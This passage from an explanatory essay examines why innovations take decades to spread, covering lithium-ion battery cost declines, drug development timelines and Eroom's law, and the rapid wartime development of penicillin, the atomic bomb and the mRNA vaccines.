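The high voltage also created a manufacturing problem. Water breaks down well below four volts, so the electrolyte had to use organic solvents, which burn and carry ions much less easily. Manufacturers compensate by making the electrodes very thin and very large, then rolling them up. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) collected data on the contents of commercial cells. A typical cylindrical cell of the late 1990s, slightly bigger than an AA battery,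 held about 300 square centimetres of aluminium foil coated with cathode material. A plastic separator only 25 micrometres thick kept the electrodes apart, and a stray speck of metal could pierce it. Sony had an advantage because it made magnetic tape, which also requires an even coating on a long, thin strip.

A chemist can test a few milligrams of a new battery material in a coin-sized cell, but a factory needs tonnes with the same purity and particle size in every batch. Customers then want proof that the battery will last. If a full charge and discharge takes six hours, a thousand cycles take 250 days, and a change to the recipe may mean starting the test again. Heat speeds up ageing, but engineers can't be sure that a month of hot testing matches several years of ordinary use. These tests take as long for a material that AI proposes as for any other.

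### The price and the learning curve

The first lithium-ion cells were expensive. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) combined 25 sets of price data and found that the inflation-adjusted price per unit of storage had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991. The price fell by an average of 13 percent a year between 1992 and 2016.

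They also fitted a learning curve, which relates a product's cost to the total quantity that manufacturers have ever made. If cost falls by a fraction $L$ with each doubling of that total, then after $n$ doublings

$$C_n = C_0\,(1-L)^n, \qquad t = \frac{n \ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $C_0$ is the starting cost and $t$ is the number of years the doublings take if cumulative output grows by a fraction $g$ a year. Ziegler and Trancik estimate $L$ at about 20 percent. Ten doublings would then leave $0.8^{10}$, or 11 percent, of the original cost, a fall of 89 percent. This takes about 26 years if cumulative output grows by 30 percent a year, but only 10 years if it doubles every year.

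The actual pace was in between. Prices fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output and by 13 percent per year, which implies that cumulative output grew by about 54 percent a year and took roughly 16 years to double ten times.

Each doubling is harder to achieve than the one before. A firm that has made 1,000 cells needs to make only 1,000 more for its first doubling, but 512,000 more for its tenth. It has to find buyers for all of them while prices are still well above their eventual level. A technology with no early market can therefore stay expensive for a long time.

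Projections based on learning curves are sensitive to small differences in $L$. Earlier studies of lithium-ion cells had put $L$ between 14 and 30 percent. Over ten doublings, the low estimate implies a fall of 78 percent and the high estimate a fall of 97 percent. Ziegler and Trancik found they could reproduce nearly all of this range just by changing which years and which type of cell they included.

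The curve also can't show that making more batteries makes them cheaper. Prices correlated reasonably well with time and the number of patents too, falling by 40 percent with each doubling of cumulative patent filings. Production and patent filings both rose over time, so correlation alone can't separate the effects of the three.

### What made the cells cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik got around this problem by working out the cost of a cell from its parts. Their model has dozens of variables, but its basic form is

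$$\text{cost per kWh} = \frac{\text{materials} + \text{other parts} + \text{factory costs}}{\text{energy stored per cell}}$$

One study compared cells of the same size from 1995–2000 and 2010–2015 and calculated how much each variable had contributed to the fall in cost, from about \$810 to \$210 per kilowatt-hour.

Almost half of the fall came from fitting more energy into the same space. The data imply that a standard cell stored about 5.3 watt-hours in the late 1990s and 10.9 in the early 2010s. Over that time, the cost of the metal can and its fittings fell only 16 percent per cell, from 56 cents to 47 cents. Their cost per kilowatt-hour, however, fell from about \$106 to \$43, because each can held twice as much energy. Cheaper materials accounted for another 39 percent of the fall.

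Ziegler and colleagues attribute 54 percent of the cost reduction to research and development, about 30 percent to economies of scale and only 2 percent to learning-by-doing, with 14 percent left over. Advances in chemistry and materials science account for roughly half of the total reduction.

The 2 percent looks surprisingly small for a product with such a regular learning curve, partly because it covers only improvements from routine production. Work on pilot production lines counts as research. Some of the study's other assignments are guesses. For instance, it splits the fall in the price of cathode materials equally between research, scale and other causes. Research still came first in nearly all the alternatives tested, so its leading role seems fairly secure for this period.

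However, the estimate leaves out most of the 1990s, because the data for the earlier period come mostly from around 2000. It also does little to explain why anyone paid for the research. Companies that sell millions of batteries have a good reason to improve them, so demand may have lowered costs indirectly by much more than the figures for scale and learning suggest.

### Phones before cars

Cylindrical cells cost about \$990 per kilowatt-hour in 2000. At that price, the cells for a phone with a 5 watt-hour battery would have cost about \$5, and those for a car with a 50 kilowatt-hour battery almost \$50,000. Phone buyers could therefore afford lithium-ion batteries long before car buyers could. By 2010–15 the average price was about \$260 per kilowatt-hour, which brought the cells for the car down to about \$13,000.

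Even then, electric cars needed government support. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* attributes their rapid growth after the late 2010s mainly to policy in China, Europe and the United States. Norway taxed petrol and diesel cars heavily and gave electric ones generous exemptions, and successive governments kept these policies. China offered subsidies and tax exemptions, made it easier to get licence plates for electric cars in large cities, and supported battery factories and charging networks.

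The cost of electric car batteries fell by more than 90 percent between 2010 and 2020, or at least 21 percent a year, much faster than the long-run average for cells. WIPO attributes the fall to scale and learning. The finding that research mattered most covers an earlier period, so the two explanations could both be right. Solar panels went through a similar change, with research contributing most to cost reductions until about 2001 and economies of scale contributing most later.

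Rapidly falling prices can also slow adoption, since buyers may wait for next year's model. The purchase price still deters many people. WIPO reports that battery-electric cars in Europe and the United States cost 10 to 50 percent more than comparable petrol models.

Batteries for electricity grids developed later still. These batteries can be bulky, but for years manufacturers had mostly served customers who needed small, light ones. When Ziegler and Trancik counted higher energy density as part of what customers were buying, their estimate of the learning rate rose from 20 to 27 percent. They suggest that batteries designed for grids, which don't need to be small and light, might become cheaper faster.

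### Other energy technologies

Lithium-ion batteries took a fairly typical time to reach mass markets, and were even slightly quick for a consumer product. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traced 13 successful technologies from their first laboratory prototype to "widespread commercialisation", defined as 20 percent of peak use. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for flat-screen televisions to 69 for cars. The International Energy Agency dates in WIPO's report use a lower endpoint, 1 percent of the market.

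| Technology | Prototype to market, then to 20% of peak use (Gross and colleagues) | Prototype to market, then to 1% of the market (WIPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries, consumer products | 12 + 15 years | – |
| Lithium-ion batteries, electric cars (Norway) | – | 29 + 6 years |
| Solar power (Germany) | 37 + 18 years | 29 + 25 years |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 22 + 18 years | 21 + 10 years |
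| Nuclear power (France) | 18 + 21 years | 18 + 6 years |
| LED lights (United Kingdom) | 10 years, then not reached by 2016 | 10 + 10 years |
| Direct reduced iron (United States) | – | 62 + 8 years |

Direct reduced iron, made by removing the oxygen from ore without melting it, took six decades to go from prototype to market. It then took only eight years to reach 1 percent.

Using 20 percent of peak use as the endpoint can distort the lag. American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, so by this definition the car became widespread only in 1954, when they had 53 million. Most people would say it happened much earlier. For products that are still spreading, the endpoint may be set too early, because nobody knows the eventual peak. Gross and colleagues also include LED lights at 24 years, even though these had not yet reached the threshold. Without them, the median would be 35.5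 years.

The lag for solar power starts with the silicon cell of 1954, more than seventy years after scientists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium.

Technologies for generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is partly because power stations last for decades and so are rarely replaced. Products that did an existing job better also spread faster than entirely new ones, with a median of 27 years compared with 35.5. However, each of these two groups has only four or five products, and two of the entirely new ones, cash cards and video recorders, took less than 30 years. The comparison is consistent with the idea that new infrastructure causes delay, but the sample is too small to establish this.

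### Science, manufacturing or demand?

The lithium-ion battery took 30 years to go from Whittingham's 1976 publication to wide use in consumer products, which Gross and colleagues date to 2006. Those years divide roughly into 9 for finding a workable set of materials, 6 for turning Yoshino's cell into a product, and 15 for spreading through the market.

Research made the cells cheaper and better throughout those 15 years, so they were not simply a wait for customers. If research accounts for the same share of this period as of the cost reduction, it explains about 8 of those years, which brings its total to 17 of the 30. This calculation is crude because it assumes that only price held buyers back and applies an estimate from one period to another. But it suggests that research problems caused roughly half of the delay, much of it after the product was already on sale.

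Demand also affected the early research. Exxon began its battery work during the oil crisis of the 1970s and gave it up in the early 1980s, when oil prices were falling. A few years later, makers of video cameras and portable phones wanted light rechargeable batteries, which gave Japanese companies a clear reason to finish developing them. The chemistry might have taken less time to develop if a similar market had existed in 1976.

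Goodenough's laboratory reported another cathode material, lithium iron phosphate, in 1997. It contains no cobalt, costs less and is much less likely to catch fire. It conducts electricity poorly, but within a few years researchers had largely solved this by using tiny carbon-coated particles. Its lasting weakness was that it stores less energy in a given volume, which made it unattractive for phones and laptops. Many carmakers, first in China, later decided that low cost and safety mattered more. By the mid-2020s it supplied close to half of the battery capacity in new electric cars worldwide, more than 25 years after its discovery.

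Much of that wait was for a suitable market, and once one existed, the material could spread quickly. Ziegler and colleagues point out that battery makers can often put a new electrode material into an existing cell design without changing everything else. Factories therefore didn't have to start from scratch, as they would for a material that needs a different kind of cell.

High-temperature superconductors have not reached a mass market. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but before 1986 all known ones needed extreme cold, usually from expensive liquid helium. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found a ceramic that worked at a higher temperature than any previous superconductor. By early 1987 other researchers had found one that worked when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. Many people expected power lines without losses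 to follow.

Forty years later, utilities have installed only a few short cables made from ceramic superconductors. The materials are brittle, and current passes poorly from one crystal grain to the next unless the grains line up almost perfectly. Manufacturers solved this by growing a thin layer of the ceramic on metal tape, but they have to keep the grains aligned over hundreds of metres, and the tape is still expensive. Physicists also don't agree on why these materials superconduct, but manufacturers have been able to make the tape without an agreed theory.

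Copper and aluminium lines lose only a few percent of the power they carry and need no refrigeration, so utilities have little reason to pay for superconducting cables. Without large orders, manufacturers can't gain much of the production experience that lowers costs. Companies trying to build fusion reactors have recently begun to buy superconducting tape in quantity for their magnets, because it can produce stronger fields than older superconductors. Their orders may bring down the price in a way that demand for power cables never did.

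## Why does a biological discovery take so long to become a drug?

The typical drug approved in the United States in the early 2010s came from a line of research that had begun to grow rapidly about 36 years earlier. About 28 of those years passed before anyone tested the drug in people, and trials and official review took about 8 more. Laboratory tools have become vastly cheaper since 1950, but companies now spend far more on research for each new drug. Much of the difficulty is that a drug's effects on cells and animals poorly predict its effects on patients, and trials in patients take years.

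### The 17-year figure

Medical researchers often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few of them measured the same thing. Three works had arrived at 17 years by different routes:

- Balas and Boren added up the lengths of separate steps, taken from several studies, from original research to use in practice. One step was a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total anything from 17 to 23 years.
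- Grant and his co-authors traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. This took 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature lungs to open, 21 years for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit of the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the average lags agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure. They also found only one study that followed research all the way to use in practice.

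The length of the lag matters to research funders because it changes the estimated return. One British estimate put the health return on cardiovascular research at 9 percent a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would be 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25. But a shorter lag isn't always better. Doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it helped.

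*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) found a longer lag. The study took clinical papers from 1990–2004 with more than 1,000 citations each and searched backwards for the first published description of each treatment. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ran from 14 to 44 years, according to Morris and colleagues. The gap ends with an influential clinical study, which may come before or after routine use. It begins when someone first described the treatment, possibly long before anyone thought of using it for the purpose studied. From the first description to the first specific use, the middle half of the cases ran from 0 to 221 years.

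These studies work backwards from research that was eventually influential. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), an earlier study by the same group, worked forwards from 101 laboratory papers published in 1979–83 that claimed clear medical promise. About twenty years later, five of the findings had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of these treatments widely. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to lead to one. Human studies came about eight times faster when one of a paper's authors worked in industry, though companies may have joined the projects that looked most likely to work.

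### Waiting for a field to mature

Choosing one founding paper for each drug involves a lot of judgment. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, used a statistical rule instead. They took the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the papers on each drug's target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. For 102 of the drugs, the count followed an S-curve on a logarithmic scale:

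$$\ln N(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}, \qquad T_{\text{start}} = t_0 - \frac{1.32}{r}, \qquad T_{\text{est}} = t_0 + \frac{1.32}{r}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of papers so far, $L$ is the logarithm of the eventual total, $r$ is the speed of growth and $t_0$ is the midpoint. The field starts at $T_{\text{start}}$, when growth accelerates most, and becomes established at $T_{\text{est}}$, when it slows most. A field that will eventually have 10,000 papers starts at about 7 and becomes established at about 1,400. Most of its papers are still to come at that point, but exponential growth is over.

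The median field started in 1974 and took 25 years to become established. Trials began about 28 years after the start, and approval came after 36 years. Ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, also took 36 years. Research on its target took off in 1976, with early work on the inheritance of the disease, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012. Sofosbuvir, for hepatitis C, took 27 years, from the start of research in 1986 to approval in 2013.

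The early start dates explain most of the difference from shorter estimates. Eder and co-authors found a median of 22 years to approval, counting from the paper that identified the target or an early version of the drug. McNamee and colleagues compared the drugs in both samples and found that the statistical start came an average of 12 years before Eder's starting point. Mansfield's average for drugs is only 8.8 years because he counted from the last academic finding needed. Cancer drugs may take especially long. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) found that first approval came an average of 44 years after the start of the field.

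McNamee and colleagues argue that the maturity of a research field also makes drug development more efficient. Drugs that entered trials after their field was established took an average of 8.5 years to go from first trial to approval, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. No drug in the sample was approved before its field was established.

The study's design probably produces some of this gap. All the drugs were approved between 2010 and 2014, and the typical field became established in 1999 or 2000. A drug that entered trials before 2000 must have spent at least ten years in them to be in the sample, while a drug that entered later could have spent far less. The study also left out 19 drugs because the literature on their targets did not fit the curve, and some of those fields may still have been growing exponentially. McNamee and colleagues warn that, without data on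 failed drugs, they can't show that immature science causes failure. The long wait before trials is a firmer result than the three-year saving.

### From target to approval

Once researchers have chosen a target, they search for a compound that affects it, often by testing large collections of chemicals. Chemists then modify the best candidates so that they are potent, reach the right part of the body and stay there long enough. Researchers also test the compounds on cells and animals for toxicity and for signs that they work. In 2010 Steven Paul and his colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that all this takes about five and a half years.

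Trials in people come in three phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they test whether it seems to work in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results to a regulator. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for priority cases.

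BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, and its partners published widely used averages for 2011–2020:

| Stage | Average time | Share of candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% |

Phase 2 eliminates the most candidates because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. By then a company may have worked on the drug for eight years, relying mainly on evidence from cells and animals.

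More recent data show no sign that development is getting faster. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by the health-data company IQVIA, gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that this matches the longest figure of the past decade and that success rates held steady. Some of this time is spent waiting between trials, and the IQVIA Institute reports that these waits grew by three months in 2025.

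Better management could shorten the intervals. It is harder to shorten the trials themselves, because they have to run until enough has happened to the patients. In a trial that compares how often two equal groups have, for example, a heart attack, the number of heart attacks needed is roughly

$$d = \frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}$$

where $h$ is the rate with the new drug divided by the rate without it. The constant assumes the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect). For a drug that cuts heart attacks by 20 percent, $h$ is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 of them. If 4 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, that takes about 17,500 patient-years, or 5,800 patients for three years. The company could enrol twice as many patients and follow them for half as long, but recruiting them takes time too, and a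 short trial can't reveal harm that appears only in the third year.

A more effective drug needs a much smaller trial. If a drug cuts heart attacks by half, a trial needs to record only about 65 heart attacks to detect the benefit. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs offer modest benefits. A better understanding of a disease could shorten trials by leading to more effective drugs.

### Eroom's law

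In 2012 the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors described the long decline in research efficiency in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They called it Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes how fast computer chips improve. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. As a formula,

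$$E(t) = E_0 \times 2^{-t/9}$$

where $E_0$ is the number per billion dollars in 1950 and $t$ is the number of years since. Over sixty years this gives a fall of about 100-fold. The fall is often put at 80-fold, which corresponds to halving every nine and a half years.

Munos (2009) looked at the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had been essentially constant. Spending grew enormously over the same period, so the number of new drugs per dollar of R&D fell. Eroom's law therefore describes the cost of drugs, not how long they took to develop.

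Over the same decades, individual steps of research became far more efficient. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Working out a protein's structure took at least a thousand times less labour than fifty years earlier. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a library of compounds against a target fell tenfold.

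Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes for the decline. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that new drugs compete with effective older ones, many of them now cheap generics. A new pop song would face the same difficulty if it had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were free. This pushes companies towards diseases that nobody can yet treat well, or towards small improvements that are hard to detect. In the heart attack example, if a new drug cut the rate by 10 percent compared with the existing drug, its trial would need to record about 2,800 heart attacks instead of 630.

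The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely removed any. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. He added that most people would not want to return to how researchers treated patients in 1950.

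The third is a habit of throwing money at problems. Research used to earn very good returns, so companies added staff and projects even where this did little to produce more drugs. This explains why spending rose, but not why any one drug would take longer.

The last cause is a bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and large-scale screening would improve a compound's chances of success in people. Screening a million compounds against a target finds the ones that bind to it most tightly, but none of them will help patients if the target matters little in the disease.

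The four causes are plausible, but they all operated during the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They also have different implications for the future, since better science could in principle fix the fourth, while excellent new drugs would make the first worse for the drugs that follow.

### Better disease models or bigger searches

Scannell and Bosley later examined the fourth cause mathematically. Every test before a human trial is a model of the disease, whether it uses a protein, a dish of cells or a mouse. A model's predictive validity is the correlation between its ranking of drug candidates and the ranking they would get from a more definitive test, ultimately in patients. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means the model is useless.

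In a simplified version of their calculation, scores on the model and true clinical value both follow a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$. The chance that a candidate with model score $y$ will succeed is then

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \rho y}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ is the clinical value needed for success. Both $y$ and $c$ are in standard deviations. Suppose only 1 percent of all candidates are good enough, so $c$ is 2.33. A company that screens more compounds can afford to be pickier about which ones it takes forward. The table shows the chance of success for a candidate that just makes the cut.

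| Model's correlation with clinical value | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 45% | 61% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 12 to 18 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 has the same effect without any extra screening. With a correlation of 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many compounds barely raises the chance of success.

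Scannell and Bosley found that an improvement of 0.1 can offset a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold change in the number of compounds. They think most people in drug discovery would consider such an improvement small or be unable to detect it. The exact trade-off depends on the assumptions, and large searches are more valuable when good candidates are extremely rare and the model is already good. The best results in the table come from combining a valid model with a large search.

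They then use this result to explain Eroom's law. A good disease model leads to good treatments, so companies have less reason to keep using the model, and research moves to diseases with worse models. In his interview with Lubroth, Scannell gives the example of drugs to reduce stomach acid, which chemists working with the pharmacologist James Black developed in the early 1970s, partly by testing compounds in living animals. They could test very few compounds, but each test showed a drug's potency, its behaviour in the body and its side effects together. Now that effective acid-reducing drugs exist, that model is of little further use, while researchers still rely on poor models of neurodegenerative diseases because they have nothing better.

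Some indirect evidence fits this account. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an analysis of 57 industrial projects in which more than two-thirds ended because of major discrepancies with the published findings. In another analysis, researchers could reproduce the main results of only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. These results show that much preclinical evidence is unreliable, though a result can be reproducible in mice and still have no relevance to people.

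Nobody has shown directly that the average validity of disease models fell after 1950. To measure a model's validity, researchers would have to test many drug candidates in both the model and patients, which is impossible for most diseases. The mathematics shows that small differences in validity can matter a great deal, but the idea that a decline in validity caused Eroom's law is still a hypothesis.

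Models matter a great deal, but Scannell told Lubroth that companies struggle to keep the benefits of investing in them. A company may spend years building a better cancer model and use it to find a target. When it publishes its first results in patients, competitors learn what the target is and can develop their own drugs against it without paying for the model. Academics can publish their models freely, but they rarely build careers on carefully checking whether a mouse resembles a patient.

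### Did the decline end in 2010?

The decline in drugs per dollar seems to have stopped soon after the period the 2012 paper covered. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, argued that efficiency had started to rise. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, a summary from a venture capital firm, describe 2010 as an apparent turning point. Scannell and Bosley had also noticed a real increase in approvals from about 2012. They credited it to better models of certain cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where molecular tests can identify the patients whose illness matches the model.

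Approvals per dollar can also rise because companies switch to different diseases. If a drug for a rare disease needs a trial of 100 people and one for heart disease needs 10,000, a company that switches to rare diseases will get more approvals per dollar, even if neither kind of drug has become easier to develop.

Scannell is now more cautious about the reversal. He told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010 rather than risen. Financial returns on research have fallen since about 2000, and he thinks they have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, though the new obesity drugs may have raised them slightly.

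The most recent figures are inconclusive, so the safest reading is that R&D productivity has plateaued since about 2010. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) combines success rates, trial complexity and trial duration in one index of clinical productivity. The index rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024 but had consistently been above 15 until 2019. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the next IQVIA report shows that productivity improved in 2025 because of stronger late-stage results, but the IQVIA Institute's own summary says the improvement "was not sustained". Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, but 30 of them only in China, so this total isn't comparable with the FDA approvals used to calculate Eroom's law.

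### What faster laboratory work would change

Eroom's law is good evidence that making some steps of research much cheaper does not necessarily produce more drugs for the same money. Sequencing, chemistry and screening all improved many times over, and the cost of a new drug still rose. The main constraints must have been elsewhere, such as in choosing targets, predicting what would work in people, or running trials that met rising standards.

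The cheaper tools may still have helped, because companies were moving to harder diseases and might have done even worse without them. Research may also be able to remove the remaining constraints. Building a disease model that predicts human results is a scientific problem, and so is working out what a target does, which took most of the 28 years before trials in the study by McNamee and colleagues. They conclude that speeding up this early science might save more time than speeding up trials. The cheaper tools mostly sped up the search for compounds, while the work of understanding a disease well enough to know what to search for may have sped up much less.

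For a company that already has a target, the possible saving is smaller. Suppose a drug needs 4 years of preclinical work, 7 years of trials and 1 year of review. Making the preclinical work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to

$$\frac{4}{10} + 7 + 1 = 8.4 \text{ years.}$$

That is a reduction of 30 percent. Even instant preclinical work would leave 8 years.

Doubling the success rate in trials would double the number of approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would still take 12 years. A higher success rate could shorten the wait for patients whose disease has no treatment, though. Suppose companies start work on one new candidate for such a disease every two years, every candidate reaches trials, and 8 percent succeed. On average, the first success would be the 12.5th candidate. Work on it would start 23 years after work on the first candidate and take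 12 years, so patients would wait 35 years for a drug. With a success rate of 16 percent, they would wait 22.5 years. Making preclinical work ten times faster, without raising the success rate, would only reduce the wait from 35 years to 31.4.

Faster preclinical work would help more if it also let companies start more candidates. If one started every year instead of every two years, and still only 8 percent succeeded, the wait would fall to about 20 years. But someone would have to pay for twice as many trials, and the extra candidates would have to be as good as the original ones. The history behind Eroom's law gives reason to doubt they would be, unless the models used to choose them also improved.

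## What made penicillin, the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines fast?

American companies went from making almost no penicillin to supplying the Allied armies in about three years. The atomic bomb took less than four years once President Roosevelt had committed to it, and the first COVID-19 vaccine reached the public eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Counted from the underlying discoveries, the lags were about 16, 6½ and 59 years. These final stages were fast largely because governments paid for risks that companies normally avoid, and because researchers had already done much of the science. Before that, penicillin was delayed a decade mainly because hardly anyone worked on it, while messenger RNA posed technical problems that took many groups decades to solve.

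### Penicillin: a decade of little work

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He published the finding in 1929, but penicillin at first impressed nobody, including Fleming, according to Invention & Technology's *From Death Comes Life*. Penicillin was unstable, and the few chemists who tried to purify it soon gave up.

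Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. By May 1940 they had enough to protect infected mice, and in February 1941 they gave it to a policeman who was dying of an infection. He improved at first, but the supply ran out and he died.

The small Oxford group took about two years to get from Fleming's old papers to a patient. It had some advantages over anyone trying in 1930, such as better freeze-drying methods. The first sulfa drugs had also shown in the mid-1930s that a chemical could cure bacterial infections inside the body, which made the search look more worthwhile. But it seems unlikely that the same effort in 1930 would have taken ten years longer, so neglect probably explains most of the gap.

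Florey went to the United States for help in 1941. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes what followed, using the records and memoirs of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran American civilian research for the war. Its medical committee treated making penicillin from mould as a production problem. The mould grew only on the surface of a liquid, so early producers needed huge numbers of shallow bottles. A government agricultural laboratory in Illinois found a richer food for the mould and strains that would grow throughout a deep, stirred tank. Pfizer could adapt what it knew from making citric acid by fermentation.

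In 1942 companies made about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat about 40 patients at a million units each. They made 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The cost of treating one patient fell from about \$200 to less than \$10.

The committee had also paid for attempts to synthesise penicillin chemically, which it originally considered the more promising route. These attempts failed during the war and may have slowed the successful fermentation programme. Gross and Sampat cite a claim that companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because a synthetic product could have made the plants worthless.

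### Fission: a bomb before a power station

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Physicists quickly saw that a chain reaction might be possible, so they did not leave the discovery neglected for a decade.

The American atomic bomb effort stayed small for almost three years. OSRD's predecessor spent a few hundred thousand dollars on it, and its leaders disagreed about whether fission would matter in this war. Roosevelt told them to proceed in October 1941, and the attack on Pearl Harbor two months later turned the programme into an all-out effort.

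Nobody knew how to make enough material for a bomb. In May 1942 there were five candidate methods, three for separating the useful form of uranium and two for making plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before any of them had been proven. If each method has a probability $p$ of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ methods works is

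$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If five methods each have an independent 30 percent chance of working, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will work. Trying all five means paying for several plants that turn out to be useless.

The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, but it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By the middle of 1943, the atomic bomb programme had dropped two of its five methods for making bomb material, and the army was building industrial-scale plants for the other three. The programme tested a bomb in July 1945.

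Commercial nuclear electricity took much longer than the bomb. Britain's Calder Hall began supplying the grid in 1956, almost 18 years after the discovery of fission, and even that date understates the lag because the station's main job was to make plutonium for weapons. The bomb was faster in large part because it had a single buyer who cared very little about cost, while a power station has to run safely for decades and compete with coal. Gross and Sampat accept a similar argument against using the Manhattan Project as a model for climate research, where a new technology must suit many users who already own working equipment.

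### Messenger RNA: forty years of technical problems

Biologists identified messenger RNA (mRNA), the temporary copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein, in 1961. A vaccine could in principle deliver the mRNA for a piece of a virus, so that the body makes that piece and learns to recognise it. Laboratories could not make mRNA to order until the 1980s, and in 1990 researchers showed that mouse muscle injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded.

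Two problems remained. Enzymes in the body destroy bare mRNA quickly, and little of it gets into cells. The immune system also treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection, which causes inflammation and reduces how much protein cells make. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that they could largely avoid this reaction by replacing one of RNA's four building blocks with a slightly modified version. Other groups solved the delivery problem with lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that protect RNA and carry it into cells. These groups had developed the nanoparticles for a different type of RNA drug, which regulators first approved in 2018.

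Here too, progress was slow partly because the work received little money and attention. Karikó struggled to win grants, her university demoted her in 1995, and few people noticed the 2005 paper at first. More money would probably have saved some years. But many chemists spent years on trial and error to make nanoparticles that were both effective and tolerable, and no group as small as Florey's could have finished all of this work in two years.

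Later results suggest that the 2005 finding was important. A COVID-19 vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used unmodified mRNA, prevented only 48 percent of cases in a 2021 trial, compared with about 95 percent for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which used modified mRNA. CureVac's vaccine also had a lower dose and was tested against newer variants, so the modification may account for only part of the gap.

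### How the last stage took eleven months

Scientists in China published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and within days Moderna had chosen a vaccine design. Researchers studying the related diseases SARS and MERS had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the best target, and had shown that two small changes would hold it in the right shape. Moderna gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March. Testing and manufacture took almost all the remaining time.

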